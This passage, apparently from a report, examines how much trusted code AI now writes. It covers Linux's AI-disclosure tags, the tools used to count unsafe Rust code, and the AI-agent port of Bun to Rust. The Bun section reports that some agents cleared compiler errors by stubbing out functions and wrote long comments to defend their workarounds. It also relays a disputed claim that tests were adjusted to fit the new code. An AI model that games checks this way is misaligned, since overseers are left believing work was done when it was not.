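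An attacker who takes over a renderer through a faulty image decoder can read the page it was displaying, but needs a second fault, in the broker or the kernel, to reach other files. The broker must therefore treat every request as if an attacker had sent it. If it accepted a file name from the renderer without asking the user, separating the two processes would do little to protect the user's files. For the confidentiality of those files, the image decoder is outside the trusted base and the broker is inside it, so AI-written code carries very different risks in the two processes. Nobody seems to have published how much AI-written code either process contains.

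### How much of Linux AI has written

More is known about Linux, because for part of 2026 the project required contributors to declare AI assistance by adding an `Assisted-by:` line to the description of each patch, or proposed change. When maintainers accept a patch, it becomes a commit, a permanent entry in the project's history, so anyone could count the tags.

LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, found very few in April. By July, Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, had counted 706 in the first test release of version 7.2, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

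| Linux version | Commits with the tag | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 31 of 14,251 | 0.2% |
| Awaiting 7.1, in April | 105 of more than 12,000 | under 1% |
| 7.2, first test release | 706 | about 5% |
| 7.3, up to the seventh test release | about 1,850 of 18,533 | about 10% |

The true shares were almost certainly higher. Linuxiac reports that many contributors didn't know about the rule and others deliberately ignored it. In the discussion of Brauner's patch *coding-assistants* (2026), Corbet mentioned at least one maintainer who removed the tags before accepting patches. Some of the rise could also reflect better compliance. A tagged commit might contain a few AI-written lines, thousands of them, or a fix that a person wrote with some help from a model. Nobody has measured how many lines of Linux AI wrote, or whether those lines contain more faults than human-written ones.

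The total volume of new code is easier to measure. Linux takes in most new code during a merge window, a period of about two weeks before each round of testing. The windows for versions 6.15 to 7.1 each brought in between 12,000 and 14,000 commits, but the 7.3 window brought in 16,267 and the 7.4 window 19,671, according to Phoronix figures reproduced by Slashdot. The 7.4 window added nearly half a million lines of code, over fifty times the amount of C code in the 2009 version of seL4.

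Phoronix attributes the surge to AI, which is plausible given the timing, but the figures don't separate AI-assisted commits from the rest. A surge in commits also doesn't necessarily mean a growing audit backlog. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, wrote in August that many of the fixes in a late test release of 7.2 came from AI tools reviewing the code, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. Each of those fixes is new trusted code that someone should check, but it also shows that an AI tool found a real fault in old trusted code.

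### Linux's rules for AI-assisted patches

The tag didn't last. Corbet recalled that it was meant to help developers find the commits a particular model had touched if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if the model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He didn't know whether the tag would ever prove useful for either purpose. In July, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, said it was already helping with many patches. He wanted to know when a patch involved a language model so that he could review it accordingly.

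Kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed abolishing the requirement that month. He argued that compliance was patchy, that the tags gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had a clear purpose for the data. To avoid the advertising, the project let contributors write "LLM" in place of a model's name, but this also removed the information that Corbet's two reasons depended on. Enforcement was harder to fix. In another July thread, a developer pointed out that contributors could simply deny using AI, and that such a rule penalises honest ones. Another replied that concealment lowers the trust between contributors and maintainers, which kernel development depends on.

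By October, Kroah-Hartman had come to support removal. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, argued that the project still needed clear expectations even if some people ignored them. Torvalds objected to restrictions on tools in general, and suggested sarcastically that the project might as well forbid compilers. According to Linuxiac, his concern was whether developers understood their code.

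Torvalds's comparison of AI to a compiler works for responsibility, since contributors answer for their patches however they made them. It works less well for reviewers' time, because AI increases the amount of source code that maintainers have to read and a compiler doesn't. Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* explains that it asks about tools because they can increase the volume of contributions while reviewers' time is scarce. Maintainers who know which patches came from a model can decide where to spend that time.

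The current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, no longer includes the tag. It still forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A human must add that line, review all AI-generated code in the patch and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that finds a bug must normally try to demonstrate it, then write and test a fix, but must never send anything to the maintainers itself. A maintainer still can't easily tell whether the person who signed off on a patch read the code closely, or at all.

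Maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes LWN's account of the decision, complains that nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI introduced a serious defect. Cover letters remain in the mailing-list archives, so the information won't be lost entirely. But anyone extending the table above will have to search emails for it, which will also make it harder to compare faults in AI-assisted commits with those in other commits.

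The project is meanwhile using AI to increase r, the amount of code that reviewers can examine. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, describes a review bot called Sashiko and kernel developer Jakub Kicinski's announcement of a budget for reviewing patches with Meta's AI resources. Kicinski's reviewers run several leading models on each patch, which helps weed out problems that one model has made up, but a fault that all of them miss still gets through. Posch gives no figures for how many faults the models catch or miss, so it is unclear whether r is keeping up with n.

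## How trusted code is counted

Counting a kernel's trusted code means counting the lines that go into the kernel. Most other programs mix trusted code with untrusted code, so the total depends on what a tool treats as one unit and how far it follows the program's dependencies. Two tools can give very different totals for the same Rust program without either being wrong.

### What each number measures

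The program below has one unsafe function, `at`, and two unsafe blocks, one inside the other. It also has a macro, `first!`, a template that the compiler expands into code wherever the program uses it.

```rust
macro_rules! first {
    ($s:expr) => { unsafe { *$s.as_ptr() } };
}
// The caller must ensure that i < s.len().
unsafe fn at(s: &[u8], i: usize) -> u8 {
    *s.as_ptr().add(i)
}
fn ends(s: &[u8]) -> u8 {
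    assert!(!s.is_empty());
    unsafe {
        let last = at(s, s.len() - 1);
        let head = unsafe { at(s, 0) };
        last + head
    }
}
fn main() {
    let (a, b) = ([3u8, 5, 7], [2u8, 4]);
    assert!(first!(a) + first!(b) == 5);
    assert!(ends(&a) == 10);
}
```

The macro reads the first byte of an array, `at` reads the byte at any position without checking that the position exists, and `ends` adds the first and last bytes. These are the common metrics and the program's score on each:

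| Metric | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe keywords | Appearances of the word `unsafe` in the source | 4 |
| Unsafe blocks | Blocks marked `unsafe` once the compiler has expanded the macros | 4 |
| Unsafe lines | Source lines that those blocks cover, each counted once | 6 |
| Unsafe density | Unsafe code divided by all code, here in lines | 30% |
| Unsafe file share | Files with any unsafe code, divided by all files | 100% |
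| Reachable unsafe code | Unsafe code in dependencies that the program can call, leaving out the standard library | 0 |
| Privileged capabilities | Kinds of access the program can use, such as files, the network or starting other programs | 0 |

The program has four `unsafe` keywords and four unsafe blocks, but the two counts include different things. The keyword count includes one on `at` and three on blocks in the source. The block count includes the two blocks in `ends` and one for each time `main` uses the `first!` macro. If `main` used `first!` ten times, the program would have 12 unsafe blocks and still only four keywords.

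The six unsafe lines are the five in the outer block and the one in the macro. The count excludes the body of `at`, because the body of an unsafe function isn't an unsafe block, but that body contains the unchecked read that the two calls in `ends` depend on.

File share is the coarsest of these metrics, since a file with one unsafe block counts the same as a file with a thousand. It is popular in research on translating C into Rust. *AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of files with unsafe code, while *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (Le-Anh, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports the share without any unsafe blocks. The latter also reports the share of public functions that callers can use without writing `unsafe`. That figure describes a library's interface, and it rises if someone removes the keyword from a function that needs it.

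### Text search, parsers and the compiler

The simplest tool is a text search program such as ripgrep, which can print every line containing `unsafe` in a folder of source files. It works even on code that doesn't compile, but it also matches the word in comments and strings, can't expand macros, and searches dependencies only if their source is included. Any search program will do, so it hardly matters whether a particular one is still maintained.

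cargo-geiger takes a Rust crate and prints a table covering the crate and all its dependencies. It parses each source file and counts the safe and unsafe functions, expressions, implementations, traits and methods. An expression is a piece of code that produces a value, such as a function call or an addition. The tool skips bare names and constants, so `at(s, 0)` counts as one expression. docs.rs' *count-unsafe 0.1.1*, the page for a small program that uses the same counting library, gives results for Cargo, Rust's package manager. Of 50,672 expressions, 238 were unsafe, or about 0.5%.

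If everything inside an unsafe function or block counts as unsafe, the example has eight unsafe expressions, three in `at` and five in `ends`. An early version of cargo-geiger would have found only four. Its source code, which docs.rs still hosts, turns a flag on when the counter enters an unsafe block and off when it leaves one, so the counter treats the rest of an outer block as safe after leaving an inner one. It also treats the body of an unsafe function as safe. The rules can also change between releases. According to the changelog in docs.rs' *geiger 0.4.8*, version 0.4.6 of the library began marking functions as unsafe if they have the `no_mangle` or `export_name` attribute, both of which fix the name other code uses to find a function in the compiled program. A team that upgraded between two measurements could have seen its count rise without changing its code.

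cargo-geiger doesn't count the unsafe block in `first!` at all. The documentation in docs.rs' *cargo-geiger* lists unsafe code inside macros as a known gap, and says the tool probably also misses code that a build script generates during compilation. The macro gap could be large. *Unsafe in Rust* attributed 47% of unsafe operations to macros, not counting those from `derive`, a feature that writes routine code for a type. This is an overestimate, because it includes code that programmers typed themselves as an argument to a macro. As for upkeep, lib.rs' *cargo-geiger* (2025) shows two releases in 2025, the later one in August, which suggests slow but continuing maintenance.

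Counting inside the compiler includes unsafe code generated by macros, which a count of the source text can miss. The Rust compiler expands every macro and builds a tree of the program, called the high-level intermediate representation, before it produces machine code. Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Source Code*, wrote an analyser that walks this tree, counts the blocks marked `unsafe` and collects the set of source lines they cover. Because the set holds each line only once, a nested block adds to the number of blocks but its lines aren't counted twice.

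This method needs code that compiles, and it covers only the code for the chosen platform and options, so a count made on Linux leaves out blocks meant for Windows. It can also include unsafe operations that no programmer wrote. *Unsafe in Rust* found 12,058 that came from `derive`. The analyser that Tadesse and colleagues published with their 2026 paper relies on compiler internals that change often, so later users may have to repair it.

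Their results also show how much the unit matters. They had a model translate C programs into Rust, once from the C code and once from a description of what each program does. The translations from C had 82 unsafe blocks covering 342 lines, and those from descriptions had 14 blocks covering 14 lines. Working from descriptions reduced unsafe code about sixfold when counted in blocks but about 24-fold when counted in lines, because the blocks in the translations from C were longer.

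Much of the code in a long unsafe block may be harmless, so a longer block is not necessarily more dangerous. In the 2016 data behind *Unsafe in Rust*, every statement needed the `unsafe` keyword in 90% of unsafe blocks. If a coding model writes longer unsafe blocks than people do, counting lines will make its code look worse than counting unsafe operations would.

### Following calls into dependencies

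cargo-geiger covers dependencies but can't tell which of their functions a program really calls. A call graph, which maps every function to the functions it calls, can answer that. The security company Trail of Bits built a tool around one when a client gave it a huge Rust codebase and little time. Its reviewers wanted to know which functions to fuzz, meaning to run on large numbers of generated inputs in search of a crash.

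Trail of Bits announced siderophile, a tool for finding unsafe code in Rust crates, in 2019. It extracts a call graph from a low-level form of the compiled program and lists the unsafe code in the source of the crate and its dependencies. For each piece of unsafe code that the crate can reach, it adds one point to every function that calls that code, directly or indirectly. A function's total is its "badness". For example, a `main` function that reaches unsafe code in both `at` and `ends` scores 2. In a cryptographic library that Trail of Bits was writing, one hashing function scored 12 and the next highest function scored 5.

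The two uses of `first!` add nothing to that score because siderophile can't inspect macros. It also can't follow calls whose target is chosen at run time. The docs.rs documentation, *siderophile 0.2.1*, warns against using the tool to prove that a crate contains no unsafe code. The tool is probably dormant, since Rust Digger's *siderophile* (2021) dates its last release to September 2022 and ecosyste.ms recorded the latest change to its code in March 2025.

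All of these tools look only for threats to memory safety. A library written entirely in safe Rust can still delete a user's files or send them to a stranger. Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Rust Crates Effectively*, built Cargo Scan to find both kinds of danger. It takes a crate's source and lists "effects", which fall into three groups:

- unsafe operations, such as following a raw pointer;
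- system effects, which are calls to library functions that use files, the network, other programs and so on;
- places where the code creates a function to hand to other code, which might run it later.

An auditor then marks each effect as safe, unsafe or caller-checked. A caller-checked effect is harmless only if callers use the function correctly. For example, a function that opens whatever file its caller names could read a settings file or a private key, so the tool adds every call to that function to the inspection list. The label amounts to a safety contract for code that Rust classifies as safe. When Zoghbi and colleagues audited hyper, a widely used web library, and its dependencies, an average of 30.8% of the effects in each package were caller-checked.

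A flaw in rust-embed, a crate that builds files into a program, shows why the callers matter. In debug mode, the crate was supposed to read files from only one folder on disk while the program ran, but it didn't check file paths properly, so a program could read files outside that folder. The check belonged in rust-embed, but the function that opened the file was in another crate. Searching the faulty code for `unsafe` or for calls that open files would therefore have found nothing.

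Zoghbi and colleagues also ran Cargo Scan on the 10,000 most downloaded crates. It found 85% of all effects in about 3% of the crates, and no effects in 3,434 of them. They conclude that those 3,434 need no human audit. This seems too generous, because they scanned each crate without its dependencies, and a crate with no effects can still return a wrong answer that a program's security relies on.

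hyper and its dependencies come to 30 packages and 160,000 lines. Auditors had to read less than half a percent of the code in the median package, but the mean was 13.1% because a few packages contained many effects. Those figures assume that an auditor reads every function containing an effect and nothing else. In the earlier `ByteVec` example, such an auditor would read the unsafe code in `get` but not the faulty `grow` function that made it dangerous, because `grow` only changes a number, which Cargo Scan doesn't count as an effect.

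Cargo Scan doesn't yet analyse build scripts. It also can't limit an audit to what changed between two versions of a crate, which matters more when code changes quickly. The project seems to be active, as Zoghbi and colleagues ran their experiments in October 2025 and published in February 2026. They also report, as anecdotal evidence, that the tool cut reviews of new crates from several days to a few hours in one commercial product.

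Google's Capslock does a similar job for programs written in Go. It follows a package's calls down to the standard library and lists the capabilities the package can use, such as `FILES`, `NETWORK` and `EXEC` (starting another program). Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* suggests comparing that list with the package's purpose. For example, a library that formats dates has no reason to use the network.

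Capslock can't determine what an outside program will do once started, and it often can't follow reflection, which lets code inspect or create types while the program runs. According to the documentation on go-mod-viewer, it reports starting outside programs and using reflection as separate capabilities, so the user learns where the analysis stopped. Capslock is more actively maintained than siderophile. pkg.go.dev's *capslock* (2025) lists a December 2025 release, and MacPorts' *capslock* had a newer one by August 2026. The Rust Foundation is developing an experimental version for Rust. Harvey, who works on it there, describes combining an analysis of compiled code with a trace of a running program's system calls.

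### How a count can fall while the danger remains

Three small edits to the example program all improve its numbers. The figures in the table cover only the program's own code.

| Metric | Original | Inner block merged into outer | `at` and `ends` moved to a dependency | `at` wrongly marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe keywords | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Unsafe blocks | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Unsafe lines | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
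| Unsafe functions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe expressions | 8 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Danger | – | unchanged | unchanged | higher |

Merging the blocks is reasonable housekeeping, as the inner one was never necessary. But the program performs exactly the same operations afterwards.

Moving the two functions into another crate reduces the count to almost zero, though the finished program still contains them. Counts for real projects can be misleading in the same way, even when nobody intends it. Zoghbi and colleagues point out that axum, a popular web framework, forbids unsafe code in its own source but relies on hyper, which contains some and has dependencies that contain more.

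The third edit is the harmful one. It removes `unsafe` from the declaration of `at` and puts a block inside the function instead:

```rust
fn at(s: &[u8], i: usize) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *s.as_ptr().add(i) }
}
```

Any code, including `ends`, can now call `at` without an unsafe block. `at(&a, 1000)` compiles and reads memory far beyond the end of the array. The contract now exists only as a comment. Undoing the edit would make the program safer but worsen every number in the table, so a team that rewards low counts would discourage the fix.

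Macros can hide unsafe calls too. `first!` places whatever its user supplies inside an unsafe block, so a programmer could pass it a call to an unsafe function and the compiler would accept it, even though the programmer never wrote `unsafe`. Clippy checks for this pattern, but by default only in macros that a crate makes public, according to Rust's *macro metavars in unsafe*.

Density can fall without anyone editing the unsafe code. If someone adds 180 lines of safe code to the example, its density falls from 30% to 3%, but a reviewer still has to check the same six unsafe lines. Since AI can produce safe code in bulk, a falling density is weak evidence that a project has become easier to audit.

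### What to publish with a count

A total on its own is almost impossible to check or compare. A usable entry for the example might read: "4 unsafe keywords at commit 3e1f9a2; `rg -ow unsafe src`, ripgrep 14.1.1; own code only, no dependencies; previous release, 4." (The commit identifier is invented.)

The entry gives the unit because the choice between blocks and lines can turn a sixfold improvement into a 24-fold one. It gives the commit so that others can count the same code, and the command and version because two versions of a tool can produce different counts. The scope shows whether moving code into a dependency could have lowered the total. A report on capabilities should also name the platform, because Capslock's results depend on which parts of Go's standard library the compiler includes, according to the pkg.go.dev page for a tool that tracks changes in those results.

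Counts of trusted code show a meaningful trend only if the counting method stays the same. A team that changes tools should also run the new tool on its old releases. It should publish the raw count next to any density.

### Whether counts are worth having

The usual objection to counting is that it ignores how hard code is to check. One unsafe block in a data structure that many threads share may take an expert days to check, whereas a thousand generated declarations of C functions may be routine. In the Cargo Scan data, a few hundred crates dedicated to declaring foreign functions distorted the totals. Such declarations made up 7.4% of all effects in the 10,000 crates, but only 1.7% once Zoghbi and colleagues left those crates out. cargo-geiger's developers seem to accept the objection, since ecosyste.ms' *cargo-geiger* (2018) describes the tool as statistical input to an audit, not as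 a verdict on security.

Counts are more useful for detecting change. If the same command finds 40 more unsafe blocks this month than last, someone can look up which commits added them and ask why, even if the blocks vary in difficulty. A project can also refuse changes that raise the total.

Checking updates for new capabilities works best when such changes are rare. According to deps.dev, Google's database of open-source packages, fewer than 2% of updates to Go packages introduced a new capability, so a maintainer has time to investigate each one. Capslock's website describes code from a 2022 attack in which one small start-up function used six capabilities, including network access and the ability to run other programs, and a maintainer would easily notice an update that added all six.

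The number of unsafe blocks is a noisier signal, particularly in a project where AI agents add thousands of lines a day and the number changes with almost every commit. Reviewers of such a project need a list of the new blocks and their locations. The totals from cargo-geiger don't provide this, but a text search of each change does, except for blocks that macros create.

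## The port of Bun to Rust by AI agents

The best-documented case of AI writing trusted code in bulk is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs JavaScript packages and runs tests. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021 in Zig, a language that, like C, makes programmers decide when to free memory and doesn't mark the code where a wrong decision would be dangerous. Anthropic, an AI company whose coding tool Claude Code runs on Bun, bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, Sumner supervised about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model while they translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days.

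*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the fullest account of the project. Sumner discloses that the Bun team works for Anthropic and says he left Zig because of memory bugs. JavaScript frees memory automatically but Zig doesn't, and where the two interacted, Bun's code often freed memory too early, freed it twice or never freed it. According to the project's rewrite plan, quoted in the Rust forum thread *TWiR quote of the week*, 75 of the 108 bugs counted would not have compiled in a language with Rust's ownership rules.

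### How the agents translated the code

Sumner decided to translate the Zig program file by file, keep its structure, and leave turning it into typical Rust until after the release. This made the new version less likely to behave differently from the old one. But Zig code uses raw pointers freely, and a faithful translation does the same, which requires `unsafe` in Rust. A good part of the unsafe code in the new Bun therefore probably comes from this decision, and is weak evidence of how often a model would choose unsafe code when designing a program itself.

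Two documents guided the agents. One was a porting guide of about 600 lines, which Claude wrote from a discussion of about three hours with Sumner on how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. In *The Pulse*, Gergely reproduces one of its rules, which forbids using raw pointers just to avoid errors from the borrow checker, the part of the Rust compiler that enforces the ownership rules.

The other document was a table of lifetimes. A lifetime is the part of a program's run during which a piece of memory stays valid. Rust often needs programmers to state lifetimes, and Zig code doesn't record them. Agents therefore traced how the program used each field of each data structure and proposed lifetimes for the difficult fields. Two more agents reviewed each proposal. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an outside analysis of the port, reports that the table had 2,253 rows, each giving a pointer's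 type of ownership and the evidence for it. Each agent translating a file had instructions to look up that file's rows, so dozens of agents didn't each have to work out ownership.

After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote the Rust version of a file, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and they were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they found a memory error in code that the compiler had accepted. The code called a C library to close a pipe and then immediately freed the pipe's memory. Because the library closes pipes a little later, it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

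Agents sharing one copy of the repository undid each other's work, so Sumner forbade most version-control commands and divided the agents among four copies, 16 to each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A person who reads 200 lines an hour would need about six and a half hours to read one minute's output.

None of this code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which were sorted by crate and given to the agents to fix. Some agents cleared errors by replacing functions with empty stubs, or wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Rules that nobody enforced had less effect. The porting guide required a status note at the end of every file, but michaellady found only one file with such a note in the merged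 code.

Once the program compiled, the agents worked through the failing tests. Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so the team could run the same tests on both versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the change, which added just over a million lines. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* that only days before the merge Sumner had said there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out". The model usage for the port would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

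Sumner says he checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the Zig and Rust versions. He also says he read a lot of the code himself, comparing the two side by side, but he doesn't say how much. According to michaellady, no second person recorded an approval.

### How much unsafe code the port contained

*AI and Rust triggers*, a thread on a FreeBSD forum, reproduces a text search run at the time of the merge, which found 10,428 lines containing `unsafe {` in 736 files. An audit that Bun (2026) published on its website a week later gave a total of 13,365. The totals probably differ because the two searches counted different things. The first search matches only blocks whose opening brace directly follows the keyword, so it misses unsafe functions and trait implementations, and it counts two blocks on one line as one. *Bun v1.3.14 Released*, an article by Node.js Tech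 Stack, gives a count of 13,044 from about the day before the merge. The article is a weak source and doesn't explain its method, but its count suggests that the higher figure didn't come from code added after the merge.

In July, Sumner reported that the Rust code contained about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords and that about 27,000 of its roughly 780,000 lines were inside unsafe blocks. He gave this share as 4%, though his figures work out to about 3.5%. He also reported that 78% of the blocks were a single line, typically a pointer received from C++ or one call to a C library. Bun doesn't seem to have published a newer count.

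A density of 3.5% is unremarkable compared with the crates that Astrauskas and colleagues studied, but the share of files containing unsafe code is more striking. The forum thread lists 1,443 Rust files at the merge, so about 51% of them contained an unsafe block. In the historical studies, at most 29% of crates had any unsafe code of their own, and a crate usually contains several files, so the share of files was probably lower still. Bun's unsafe code is spread thinly over a large part of the program, which makes it harder to audit.

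The table estimates how long one person would need, at an assumed 200 lines an hour.

| What the reviewer reads | Lines | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lines inside unsafe blocks | 27,000 | 135 |
| Every file that contains an unsafe block | about 400,000 | about 2,000 |
| All the Rust code | 780,000 | 3,900 |

The middle row is based on the assumptions that files with unsafe blocks are of average length and that their share hadn't changed since the merge. These files are probably longer than average, since a long file has more chances to contain an unsafe block.

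For the audit, 2,000 hours is a better estimate than 135, because an auditor has to check the whole module, as the `ByteVec` example shows, and a Rust file is usually a module. The 135 hours, less than a month's work, would be enough only to compare each unsafe operation with its safety contract.

Even that may be too low. A reviewer can stop at the module's edge only if the important fields are private, and Zig has no private fields. A close copy of a Zig program is likely to leave many fields open to the rest of the crate or the whole program. Where that happens, the code a reviewer must read grows towards the full 780,000 lines, about two years' work for one person. Moving those fields behind private interfaces would save auditors a lot of time.

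### The audit of 21 May

The audit on Bun's website is labeled "AI generated". It sorts the 13,365 unsafe sites into 15 patterns and estimates what it would take to remove each one. Performance, habits carried over from Zig, and calls to code in other languages account for two-thirds of the sites.

The audit counts a site as fixed only if safe code cannot cause undefined behaviour there in a release build, the version that users run. A debug assertion doesn't qualify, because the compiler leaves it out of release builds. Neither does a wrapper that merely hides the condition its callers must meet, like the version of `at` wrongly marked safe in the earlier example.

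By this standard, the audit estimates that Bun could replace about 9,300 of the sites, or 70%, with safe code and would have to keep about 4,000. Most of the calls to C and C++ would stay, behind wrappers. The first of the plan's eight steps repairs functions that Bun presents as safe but that safe code can misuse. This would not change the count, but it is sensible to do first because those functions are dangerous now, while many of the 9,300 sites may be harmless.

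For the estimate, two AI classifiers examined sites independently, and a third agent settled their disagreements by reading the code. According to the audit, the results are less reliable where the classifiers often disagreed. The audit examined only the four largest patterns site by site, and outcomes for the others are estimates. The team published the raw classifications, so an outsider could check a sample, though nobody seems to have reported doing so.

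The audit also compares Bun with other JavaScript runtimes written in Rust, by unsafe sites per 1,000 lines. It mainly finds that this density depends on how close the code is to C or C++. The density is highest in a package that only connects Rust to a C++ engine and lowest in a runtime with its own engine in Rust. Bun keeps everything in one repository, while its rival Deno puts the connection to its engine in a separate package, `rusty_v8`, and writes much of the rest in TypeScript. A commenter in the online discussion *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged* thought that a comparison between the two had missed this difference. Counting only Deno's main repository would make Bun look worse than it is, because the dangerous code in Deno is elsewhere.

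Between the audit and Sumner's July post, the total fell only slightly, from 13,365 to about 13,000, so users received the program with nearly all of its unsafe code still in place. This is consistent with Sumner's plan, which was to reduce unsafe code gradually after releasing version 1.4, and he expects the number to fall.

### What people and agents found wrong

Within days of the merge, someone reported that Bun's code failed basic checks by Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour in Rust code as it runs. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the example in the bug report. The code creates a `PathString`, which holds a file path, from bytes in memory. It then frees the bytes and requests the `PathString`'s contents. This returns a reference to the freed memory, and the caller never has to write `unsafe`. The type's constructor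 had discarded the lifetime that the compiler would need to reject this.

So `PathString` was an unsound wrapper. The report proved that code could misuse it, but didn't show that any code in Bun did. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary of the same report, says a proposed fix marked the constructor as unsafe. This change would make the program safer but raise its count of `unsafe` keywords. By July, Bun's automatic tests ran Miri on a growing part of the code.

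A subtler problem arose from the translation itself. When a Rust function receives a mutable reference, written `&mut`, the compiler assumes that nothing else will read or change that memory while the function is using it. This simplified function shows how a program can break the assumption:

```rust
fn read_all(&mut self) {
    while !self.closed {
        run_javascript(self.callback); // may close this connection
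    }
}
```

The function doesn't pass `self` to `run_javascript`, so the compiler may assume that the call can't change `closed` and read the value only once. If the JavaScript code then closes the connection through a separate pointer, the loop still relies on the old value and continues to use a connection that no longer exists. Ordinary Zig pointers don't carry this assumption, so the same lines can be correct in Zig and wrong in Rust. The function above contains no unsafe code. The `unsafe` would be wherever the program created the second pointer, perhaps in another file.

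Before the merge, the agents searched for this pattern. According to michaellady, they found 277 candidates, of which 73 survived a review. They then inspected the compiled machine code and confirmed that 23 had gone wrong. Another 46 broke the rule without any visible effect so far, but a new compiler version could change that. The main fix changed the script that generates the link between JavaScript and Rust, so that most of the affected functions no longer receive a mutable reference. The agents patched other functions individually. Two days after the merge, michaellady found that the agents had missed one of the 23, `handle_reading`, which processes encrypted connections.

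These figures call for some caution because michaellady compiled the analysis with five AI research agents, and an earlier version included the false claim that the main remedy had never been added. Sumner's post confirms the table of lifetimes and the number of files, and the repository's commit log confirms a set of security fixes described in the analysis. But there seems to be no second account of the aliasing search itself. The agents' reports on it were in the repository until just before the merge, when the team deleted them along with the porting guide and a list of 26 known differences between the Zig and Rust versions. michaellady recovered copies from the branch's history. Deleting these files was a poor choice because the project's main problem is showing outsiders what has been checked.

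The analysis also treats late changes to the tests as a sign that the team was adjusting them to suit the new code. At least one of these changes has an innocent explanation. One test passed only if deeply nested input exhausted the program's stack, a limited area of memory. The Rust version used less stack, so it handled the input and failed the test. Sumner says the team did not skip or delete any tests.

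Two days after the merge, the team fixed 36 attacker-reachable security issues in the package manager, web server, database drivers and other parts of Bun, according to *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026), a log of the repository's changes. Neither the log nor michaellady's analysis shows how many of these the port introduced and how many were already in the Zig version.

The team dropped three automatically applied fixes from that batch because they were wrong. One introduced a use of freed memory. Another stored a short-lived reference in a place meant for permanent ones. The third added a check that failed to stop files from escaping their intended folder. All three were meant to make trusted code safer, but the first two would have added new memory errors. The mistakes were caught before the merge, but they show that a fix written by an agent needs as much review as the code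 it repairs.

The port also introduced ordinary bugs. By July the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, which were things that worked in Zig but broke in Rust. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` runs the expression inside it in every build, but the agents translated one call as Rust's `debug_assert!`, which release builds omit along with the expression inside it. That expression updated a list of files for the development server, so in release builds the server sometimes failed to reload pages. The tests missed this bug, and counting unsafe code would not have revealed it.

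### Releases and the queue of changes

The Rust version was in wide use before its official release. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, and Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues announced the first stable version in Rust on 20 August (*Bun 1.4*, 2026). Sumner reported fixes for another 166 issues on 10 October (*Bun v1.4.3*, 2026). Version 1.4.4 was the latest in mid-November, according to a developer's notes on upgrading (エンジニアノート, *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ*, 2026).

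Meanwhile, agents kept proposing changes faster than the project could deal with them. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests (changes waiting for a decision) from robobun, the project's bot, on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. According to Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, by mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests from all contributors, and robobun had made 15,800 commits in a month, compared with Sumner's 790. Piirainen also quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

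An open pull request adds nothing to the trusted computing base until someone merges it, so it isn't part of the audit backlog. Some of the open pull requests would never touch Rust code, and many may be duplicates or unneeded fixes. A long queue could even mean that the team is being selective about what it merges. But it also shows that checking and merging code, rather than writing it, now limits how fast Bun changes, and it puts pressure on the team to check less.

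By July, the Bun team had completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and addressed the findings. The team also fuzzes Bun's parsers (the parts that interpret JavaScript, CSS and other formats) around the clock. By then, the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests. Claude writes each fix, and people review it.

### The dispute over what the port did

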